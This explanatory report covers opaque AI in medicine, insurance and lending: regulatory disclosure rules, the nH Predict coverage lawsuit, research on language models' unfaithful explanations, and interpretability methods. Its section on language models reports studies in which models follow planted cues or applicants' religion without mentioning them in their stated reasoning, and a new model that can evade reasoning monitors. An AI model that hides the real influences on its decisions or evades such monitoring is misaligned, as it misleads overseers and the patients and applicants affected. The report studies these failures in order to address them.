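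For software that isn't urgent, the law effectively lets a maker offer an explanation instead of evidence the FDA has checked. The risk is that the explanation may not show how often the software fails. A doctor who could review the basis of Epic's first model might have objected to the antibiotics, but she couldn't have worked out how many cases the model would miss. The FDA reduces this risk by recommending that makers describe their validation results. But the recommendations aren't binding, and the results can come from the maker's own tests, as Epic's did.

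### What a regulated device has to show

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The evidence is often a test on stored patient data. The FDA doesn't always ask for a clinical study, let alone a trial showing that patients do better. Black-box models can qualify through 510(k) or either of the other two routes, which are "de novo" review for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk, and full approval for the riskiest devices, which requires more evidence of safety and effectiveness.

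In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles called *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agencies ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. This is close to what the FDA recommends for software that is exempt from regulation, though the principles cover more audiences, including patients and hospital managers. This information may be all a hospital gets for exempt software, because the FDA hasn't reviewed evidence for it as it has for a regulated device.

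The FDA considers sepsis alarms to be medical devices, but it may not have cleared every alarm in use. A hospital has to ask its supplier whether its alarm has been cleared.

### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

A separate federal rule required vendors to disclose facts about their predictive tools, whether or not the FDA considered those tools devices. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for record software. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review, so the rule affected nearly every hospital.

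From January 2025, the vendor of a certified product that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these facts, which included who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks. The facts had to be in plain language, but the vendor could put them behind a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule also covered another company's tool if the vendor supplied it as part of its product.

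ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025 and finalised the change on 26 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*) but removed only 14. It still dropped both the disclosure and risk management duties for predictive tools, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

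ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the information's main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. This is a good objection, since nobody expects a nurse answering an alarm at night to study the training data. Leaving safety to the FDA also does little for exempt software, which the agency doesn't review.

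The 31 facts would have given some help to a hospital considering Epic's first model. A full account of the model's inputs and validation should have revealed the antibiotics and the billing codes. But the performance figure would still have come from Epic, and a buyer might have found an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 reassuring. Disclosure works best when the hospital then tests the vendor's figures on its own patients, much as US supervisors expect banks to check the models they buy.

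Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that depends on one supplier for all its records has less bargaining power and probably fewer staff to run its own test.

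## Predicted recovery times and refused care: the nH Predict lawsuit

Patients cannot test a program their insurer uses the way a hospital can test a sepsis alarm on its own records. One such program, nH Predict, estimates how long someone will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which the large US health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of letting these estimates decide when it stopped paying for care. The company says only doctors make those decisions. As of September 2026, no court had decided which account is true.

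### What the program estimates

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The plans pay for post-acute care, meaning nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, if the patient needs it. An insurer may review a case before the patient enters a facility (prior authorisation) and again during the stay.

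According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients to produce an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the tool estimates how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, and the risk of a return to hospital.

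These estimates can help a family order a walking frame or arrange home care in time, but they work much less well as a limit on coverage. Suppose ten similar patients needed 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 32 days. The average is 17 days, so a program that predicts 17 for each patient is right on average. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, four of the ten lose their cover too early, one of them by 15 days.

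Past records also show how long patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. If insurers ended some of those stays early, the program would learn from the shortened stays, much as the pneumonia models learned from asthma patients who had received intensive care. Ordinary validation could then be badly misleading, because an insurer that stopped paying on the predicted date would find that its predictions closely matched the actual discharge dates.

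### What the patients allege and how the company replies

| Allegation | UnitedHealth's reply |
|---|---|
| The company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. | Only physicians refuse care, and they don't rely on nH Predict. |
| It set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the prediction. | Denied |
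| Staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary. | Denied |
| Appeals reverse over 90% of refusals. | Denied, and the figure appears to cover other insurers too. |

The denials come from UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

In the company's account, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who decide by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a stay. A short estimate could therefore cause a patient's care to be questioned sooner, even if a physician makes the final decision.

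The alleged 1% target would matter more. On a 17-day estimate, 1% is about four hours, so a target applied to each patient would leave almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an employee's average across patients, the employee could let one patient stay longer only by getting others out sooner.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped. It told him by letter that more days there were "not medically necessary" and that someone had recommended a safe discharge plan. The amended complaint alleges that the company never reviewed his therapist's notes, which recorded weakness and reduced movement. The company denies this. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

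UnitedHealth first refused to keep paying two weeks into Glennette Kell's stay, when she had a metal frame pinned to her leg and couldn't walk. She appealed to an independent reviewer and won, but the company had sent her a second refusal the day before. In October 2023 she appealed another refusal and lost. She alleges that after each refusal she asked for the name of the doctor responsible and the company wouldn't give it.

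### What the 90% figure counts

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure based on the outcomes of appeals. In the original complaint, they said that federal administrative law judges reversed about 90% of the refusals that reached them (BenefitsPRO, 2023). In the amended complaint, they also count reversals in insurers' internal appeals, and give a separate figure of over 80% for prior authorisation, taken from a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, found the 90% claim circulating on social media as breaking news nearly three years after the case began.

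Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 patients, 100 appeal and 90 win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the reversals make up only 9% of all refusals. Judging from the appeals alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every patient who didn't appeal was rightly refused, to 99%, if none of them were.

Appealed refusals aren't a fair sample of all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal if they have strong evidence or a determined family. This makes the refusals look worse than they are. But some of the sickest patients may have good cases and be too ill to appeal. The amended complaint gives an appeal rate of roughly 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed 11.7% of refused prior authorisation requests in Medicare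 Advantage in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. High reversal rates are therefore common across Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they use nH Predict.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in when a case reaches a judge, so that no case gets far enough for the courts to review. If so, many of the reversals were not rulings that the patient was right, which weakens the figure further. The figure also excludes patients whose care the company approved, although nH Predict made estimates for some of them too.

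A better measure would take a random sample of all refusals and have independent doctors review each patient's notes. Without seeing the program's estimate or the insurer's decision, they could judge whether the patient still needed care. This would show how often the insurer's refusals were wrong. Measuring the program's own error would require comparing its estimates with the number of days of care the doctors thought each patient needed.

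### The Senate's figures

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers in a majority staff report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused these requests at about three times their overall refusal rate for prior authorisation, and Humana at more than 16 times its own.

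UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate doubled in the years after naviHealth began managing these cases in July 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs but doesn't show that the program caused the increase. naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic changed who needed care. The figures are for requests to start care, while Lokken and Kell lost cover during their stays. UnitedHealth says that its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation, and that its coordinators stopped using it for those reviews in May 2023.

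### What the court ordered the company to disclose

The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers make coverage decisions. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth told customers in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care, and the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether each refusal was medically right. The judge also excused the patients from finishing Medicare's lengthy appeals process, reasoning that it would be futile if their allegations were true.

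UnitedHealth then resisted many of the plaintiffs' requests for documents. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins settled the dispute on 9 March 2026 in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
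| Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on post-acute care | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth staff |
| What its internal AI Review Board wrote about nH Predict, and who sat on the board | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
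| The staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | The thousands of staff involved in all such cases |

The judge ordered documents going back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth started using the program, so that the plaintiffs can see whether policies or staff incentives changed. She kept the source code private because she wasn't persuaded it was relevant to the contract claims. That seems right for this lawsuit. If managers punished nurses for departing from the estimate, emails and pay records would show it better than the code would. But the plaintiffs won't get the data either, so they may struggle to test whether the estimates were any good.

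By September 2026, the case had not reached trial, and the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected customers. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review by clinicians that it promised. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that the judge allowed this defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

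Humana faces a similar class action over its Medicare Advantage plans. In its August 2025 *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky granted only part of Humana's request to dismiss the case.

### Rules that require a clinician and an individual reason

Federal regulations require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable health professional must review the decision. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied these requirements to programs like nH Predict. It told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but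 could not end post-acute care based on the prediction alone.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar rules for state-regulated health insurers. An AI tool must take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it.

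Other states have passed similar laws, which differ in how much they let algorithms decide. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, says that an algorithm may not be the sole basis for such a refusal. Texas went further in 2025 and barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions comes closer to requiring an explanation. Its rule that human reviewers must be able to understand the main factors behind an output also applies to insurance and health care.

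These state laws may not help patients like Lokken. The Minnesota court held that federal law overrides the Oregon, Minnesota and California claims-handling laws the plaintiffs relied on. It didn't consider SB 1120, but its reasoning would probably apply to any state rule about how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage.

CMS is also testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. The trial, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes. Technology companies screen the requests, and only a licensed clinician can refuse one. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse more requests, whether or not anyone can understand their software.

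Most of these rules require a responsible clinician and a reason that fits the patient, but none requires an inherently interpretable model. An insurer could use a neural network to estimate the length of a stay, as long as a doctor examined the patient's records and made her own decision.

### Which part was opaque?

Patients could have been in the dark about three different things, and a readable model would reveal only one of them.

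| What was hidden | What a patient couldn't tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Why it predicted 17 days for her | Her report, the facts it used, and tests against how long patients needed care |
| Any target for staff | Whether employees risked their jobs by letting her stay longer | Disclosure of targets, or a ban on them, and records of how often staff departed from the estimate |
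| The criteria for refusal | What evidence would have shown that she still needed care | The Medicare rule she failed to meet and the notes that the doctor relied on |

Opacity about the coverage criteria is the easiest kind to fix. UnitedHealth Group says a patient gets a notice when her coverage is ending but a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she knows exactly what she would be disputing. A US lender, by contrast, must give or offer its reasons before any dispute. Insurers could send the detailed explanation with the first notice.

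A target for staff would be harder to detect. Suppose nH Predict were a points score that added two days for living alone and three for a broken hip. Any nurse could check the sum, but her manager could still penalise her for exceeding it. Requiring a doctor to decide doesn't solve this either if the doctor has a similar target or too little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The program simply checked whether a test or treatment matched a list of approved diagnoses. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for routine procedures and that its reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care.

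The plaintiffs' experts could test whether the estimate was used as a target without examining the model's internals. Refusals clustered around the predicted discharge date would be suspicious but not conclusive, because coordinators also use the estimate to schedule reviews. A better test would compare patients whose notes show similar needs but whose estimates differ, say 14 days and 21. If doctors decided on the notes alone, both groups should keep their coverage for about the same time. If patients with the 14-day estimate regularly lost coverage a week earlier, the estimate was affecting the decisions, even if doctors signed the letters.

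## Language models that explain their own answers

nH Predict produces a number of days and no reasons. A language model can write a page of reasons for almost anything it recommends, and the same model can draft a loan memo and suggest a diagnosis. This makes language models the strongest case for treating opacity as one problem. A bank and a hospital that both use gradient boosting share a training program, but each fits its own trees to its own records. If both use the same language model, they share the finished model, including its faults.

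Lenders don't usually let a language model set the risk score. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that such models tend to predict less accurately than established methods on tables of figures, but are getting better at extracting useful facts from text. A loan officer is therefore more likely to get a written summary of an application from a language model than a risk score, ending with a recommendation and some reasons. A doctor might get a similar summary about a patient.

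### Reasons that are just more text

If a loan officer asks a language model for a recommendation and then for the reasons, the model generates the reasons the same way it generates all its text, by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that the model has no information about how it arrived at the recommendation when it writes these reasons. That may be slightly too strong, because the model can reuse internal values it computed from the earlier text, but nothing guarantees that the reasons describe those values correctly.

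Unlike SHAP and counterfactual explanations, a language model's explanation of its own answer does not involve testing what changes the output. The model has learned from many human explanations what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like, so it can give one even when something else caused the refusal.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is better than explaining the answer afterwards, because the reasoning can affect the answer. But the written reasoning may still omit something that influenced the result. In the EU, such an omission could be a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires firms to explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data.

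### Planting a cue

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a cue to a question. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again, adding a line in which the user suggests the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the added line probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions that line.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% when the cue was an answer suggested by the user.

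Users often see less than the researchers did, because the working may be separate from the answer, and several developers show customers only a summary of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a cue had changed the answer:

| The working | The answer shown to the user | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cue | Mentions the cue | 32.4% |
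| Mentions the cue | Omits it | 55.4% |
| Omits the cue | Mentions it | 0.5% |
| Omits the cue | Omits it | 11.8% |

The model's written reasoning mentioned the cue in 88% of cases, but its answer left the cue out in about two thirds. These figures come from a keyword search that counted any mention of the cue, even one that played down its influence.

Newer models' written reasoning isn't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI warned that its GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitoring, though mainly in tests that instructed it to try. The company also reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning could be monitored compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

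The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in which the right option always came first, and found that models followed these features while giving unrelated reasons. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length. Young reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that left out a cue also tended to be longer, so a doctor shouldn't take length as a sign that an explanation gives the model's real reasons.

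Some of these cues have everyday equivalents. Suppose a family doctor's referral letter suggests pneumonia. A hospital's language model processes the letter and also suggests pneumonia, but its explanation cites only the patient's cough and temperature. The hospital doctor may treat this as an independent second opinion when it was partly based on the letter.

### How much the cue tests prove

The rates depend on how the models' written reasoning is judged. Young cites earlier research in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between 25% and 39% may therefore be partly due to the method of judging, but no reasonable method would make either figure reassuring.

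*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, if a user suggests option C, the model might examine that option more carefully and find a good argument for it. The argument would then be a real cause of the answer, though not the only one.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more practical approach and tests whether the reasons a model gives help an observer predict what it will do next. In one set-up, the observer reads the model's assessment of a patient's heart and the reasoning behind it, then predicts its assessment of a slightly different patient. The paper reports that the explanations improve these predictions. This is useful to a validator who wants to know roughly how a model treats blood pressure, but less so to a patient whose assessment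 depended on the one factor the explanation left out.

### One method for medical questions and social bias

Researchers can plant a cue in a question and check whether the model's reasons omit it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead examined whether the reasons identify which facts already in the question influenced the answer. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

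Their method has three steps. First, a separate language model lists the facts in a question and writes versions in which one fact is missing or different. The team runs each version 50 times and measures how far the answers shift:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) ÷ P(y))

Here P(y) is the share of runs that gave answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is the share after the change. If a model splits evenly between two treatments but chooses the first 80% of the time after a fact is removed, that fact's effect is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. If the shares stay the same, the effect is zero. When there are several altered versions, the team averages their effects.

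Next, the team counts how often the model's explanations cite each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these counts and the sizes of the facts' effects. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with the smallest.

One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, was very thin and refused food. The models had to choose a long-term treatment. These are the results for three of the facts:

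| Fact | Effect on Claude | Claude's explanations citing it | Effect on GPT-4o | GPT-4o's explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Her blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| She refused further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The patient's mental state affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor relying on those explanations to check the recommendation would have looked at her blood pressure instead.

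On the medical questions overall, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. On the social bias questions, they scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. GPT-3.5, the older model, scored highest both times, but each set had only 30 questions, so the margins of error are wide and the order could easily be different. All three models are now old.

The same method found unfaithful explanations in both fields, which supports the view that they share the problem, but the explanations left out different things. On the bias questions, the GPT models' explanations repeatedly omitted people's social identity even when it influenced the answer. On the medical questions, the explanations also seldom mentioned demographic facts, but those facts had little effect on the answers. The medical explanations were instead misleading about which clinical evidence had influenced the answer. A bank would worry most about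 the first kind of omission because it can conceal discrimination, while a doctor needs to know about both.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. They deleted each clinical concept that a model had cited and asked the question again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer was right.

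That figure is less serious than it sounds. A good doctor who gives five reasons for a diagnosis would usually keep it if one were removed, because the other four still support it. Easy cases have more evidence than they need, which may be why correct answers changed less. The deletions are also hard to interpret. The paper's worked example counts DiGeorge syndrome as a real cause, but the case summary never mentions that diagnosis, so it isn't clear what the team deleted.

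Bolla and colleagues also warn against using one model to check another. The warning makes sense, because two models that agree may both have relied on the same misleading clue. Two of the models they tested gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9.3% of the concepts they cited. Much of that mismatch may come from different wording, though, since repeated runs of a single model shared just 3% to 13%.

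### Loan applications that differ by one sentence

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for details that change a language model's decision but don't appear in the reasons it gives. One task used 2,500 artificial loan applications. A language model read a few of them and suggested details that might matter, such as the applicant's tone or religion. To test a detail, the team produced two versions of each application, meant to differ only in that detail, and asked seven models to approve or reject both.

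They reported a detail if it shifted approvals by more than chance could explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. These are the main results for loans:

| Version approved more often | Models | Difference in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
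| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Ethnic minority applicant | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a single sentence about religion. Religion appeared in neither explanation. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was a decisive problem in the rejection but was outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the approval.

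A single pair like this proves little because a language model can give different answers to the same question by chance, but the difference of 3.7 points across 2,500 pairs is much harder to explain that way. Only 12.4% of the responses cited religion when the decision flipped.

The debt ratio may well have influenced both decisions, but it was the same in both, so it can't explain why they differed. If a US lender copied the model's reasons into an adverse action notice, the applicant would read about her debts but not learn that a sentence about her religion had affected the decision. A lender who trusted the memo could violate Regulation B without knowing it.

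Some of the reasons did include demographic details. Religion came up so often in the other six models' reasons that the team set the religion test aside for them. Demographic details appeared far more in the reasons from Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, than in those from the rest, though they were sometimes described as irrelevant to the loan. An officer reading Grok's reasons would at least have been alerted to these details.

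Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to be biased. The method found 85% of the biases that the model was told to leave out of its explanations, and correctly set aside all of those the model stated openly. It is less reliable at showing why a detail matters, because a language model wrote the paired applications and may have changed more than the intended detail. The team discarded 42% of the proposed details for that reason. The applications were also artificial, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

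Other lending tests found much larger and much smaller effects. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for mortgage software, asked models which deposits in a bank statement might come from abroad. On average, the models flagged deposits from people or companies with non-English names 58.3 percentage points more often. A mortgage applicant whose employer has a Polish name could face extra questions about her salary. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The approval rates were almost identical, at 27.13% and 27.27%. The model had to answer with one letter, so it gave no explanation to check.

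### Patients described in different words

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They wrote 32 versions of each case, with the same clinical facts but different social details. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

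Writing style can also affect a model's recommendations. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians on cases that varied in the patient's gender and the style of the text. The models' treatment recommendations changed measurably, while the clinicians' stayed mostly the same. However, a language model had rewritten the cases and may have blurred or dropped some clinical details, so some of the changes may have been responses to different evidence. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe their own cases.

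These findings come from comparing the models' recommendations, so they don't depend on how the models explained them. It is less clear whether a doctor reading the explanations would have noticed anything. The closest evidence comes from Matton and colleagues' exam questions, where demographic details hardly affected the GPT models. But exam questions have one right answer, and social details have more room to influence a decision such as whether to order a scan. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and notes that tests exist for exam questions but not for the long free-text records that hospitals keep.

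Clinicians may also be poor at spotting unfaithful reasons, since heat maps did little to help them notice a biased model in Jabbour's trial. Unfaithful reasons could be even harder to spot in text, because a paragraph that cites the right symptoms in good medical English doesn't look odd, as a heat map highlighting the spine in a pneumonia case does.

### Tracing an answer inside the model

Another approach examines the model's internal values instead of what it writes about itself. A language model computes long lists of numbers for each piece of text, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second neural network, rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as pregnancy or high blood pressure.

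In circuit tracing, researchers build a replacement model that uses features to imitate the original, then work out how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Because the replacement only approximates the original, they test the result by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one prompt, they described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer was visual disturbances.

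The prompt never named a disease, but inside the model, the features for pregnancy, blood pressure and the other findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Those features then activated features for its other signs, including disturbed vision. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This change is much stronger evidence than a written explanation because it shows that an intermediate diagnosis helped produce the answer.

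The same work documents a false explanation. The model correctly answered 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When asked how it did this, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Its features showed that it had learned to add differently, with one path estimating the total and another working out the last digit.

Such tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only a fraction of the mechanism, so a hospital couldn't rely on it for every patient.

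### What the inside of a mortgage model revealed

In 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, examined how Gemma 3 12B processed applicants' names. They averaged the difference in the model's internal values between applications with Black-associated and white-associated names. The model made almost the same decisions for both groups, but the internal difference grew through nearly all of its 48 layers before almost vanishing in the last one.

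To find out whether it could affect a decision, they added it to the internal values of individual applications:

new values = old values + α × average difference

where α sets the strength of the push. They tried this on 32 approved applications with white-associated names. With α at 40 in some of the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black-associated names the other way had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the applications that flipped most easily were those with Black-associated names.

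The experiment shows that the model still holds information about race in a form that can change its decisions, but not that race influenced any ordinary decision. The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the internal values, so multiplying it by 40 is a very large change, and no bank would run the model in that state. A bank that found equal approval rates has good evidence of equal treatment under the instructions it tested, but it should test again if it changes those instructions.

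The team also searched for the features responsible, using ready-made sparse autoencoders for four of the layers, but found none that clearly represented race. The information may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to separate it. A validator who looked only for a feature labelled "race" would have wrongly concluded that the model held no such information.

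### Evidence a bank or hospital can use

None of the rules for banks, insurers or medical devices described so far calls for evidence from inside a language model, and the US bank guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI. An examiner would also have trouble judging a traced circuit, because even the researchers can explain the model's behavior on only some of their prompts.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Tripathy and Buckmann could change Gemma's internal values because Google publishes the model's weights. A hospital that rents a closed model can only send it text and read the reply.

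That is enough for the paired tests, which work the same way on loan files and patient records. The organisation takes real cases, changes one detail that shouldn't matter, and counts how often the recommendation flips in each direction. The organisation needs many pairs, because with only 100, a difference of four percentage points could mean four flips that all went the same way, which would happen by chance one time in eight. With 1,000 pairs, the same difference could mean 40 flips in the same direction, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

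Staff can then search the written reasons for the detail that caused the flips. If the detail is missing, they know loan officers or doctors won't catch the problem by reading those reasons. The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the detail first. A bank would probably test names but might never think to test a formal tone.

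## The case for accepting a reliable model without an explanation

A bank or hospital can run paired tests on a language model without understanding how it works. Some philosophers argue that good test results are enough, and that insisting on an explanation as well can do harm. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls this position the "Validation View". The best-known argument for it is that doctors have long used treatments nobody could explain.

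### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London made the argument in 2019. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is reasonable to demand explanations from experts who know the causes at work, such as an engineer who can show why a bridge will stand.
2. Medicine often lacks this knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods.
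3. Doctors can trust such treatments anyway if trials show that they work.
4. Theories about causes are a less reliable guide than trials, and have often misled doctors.
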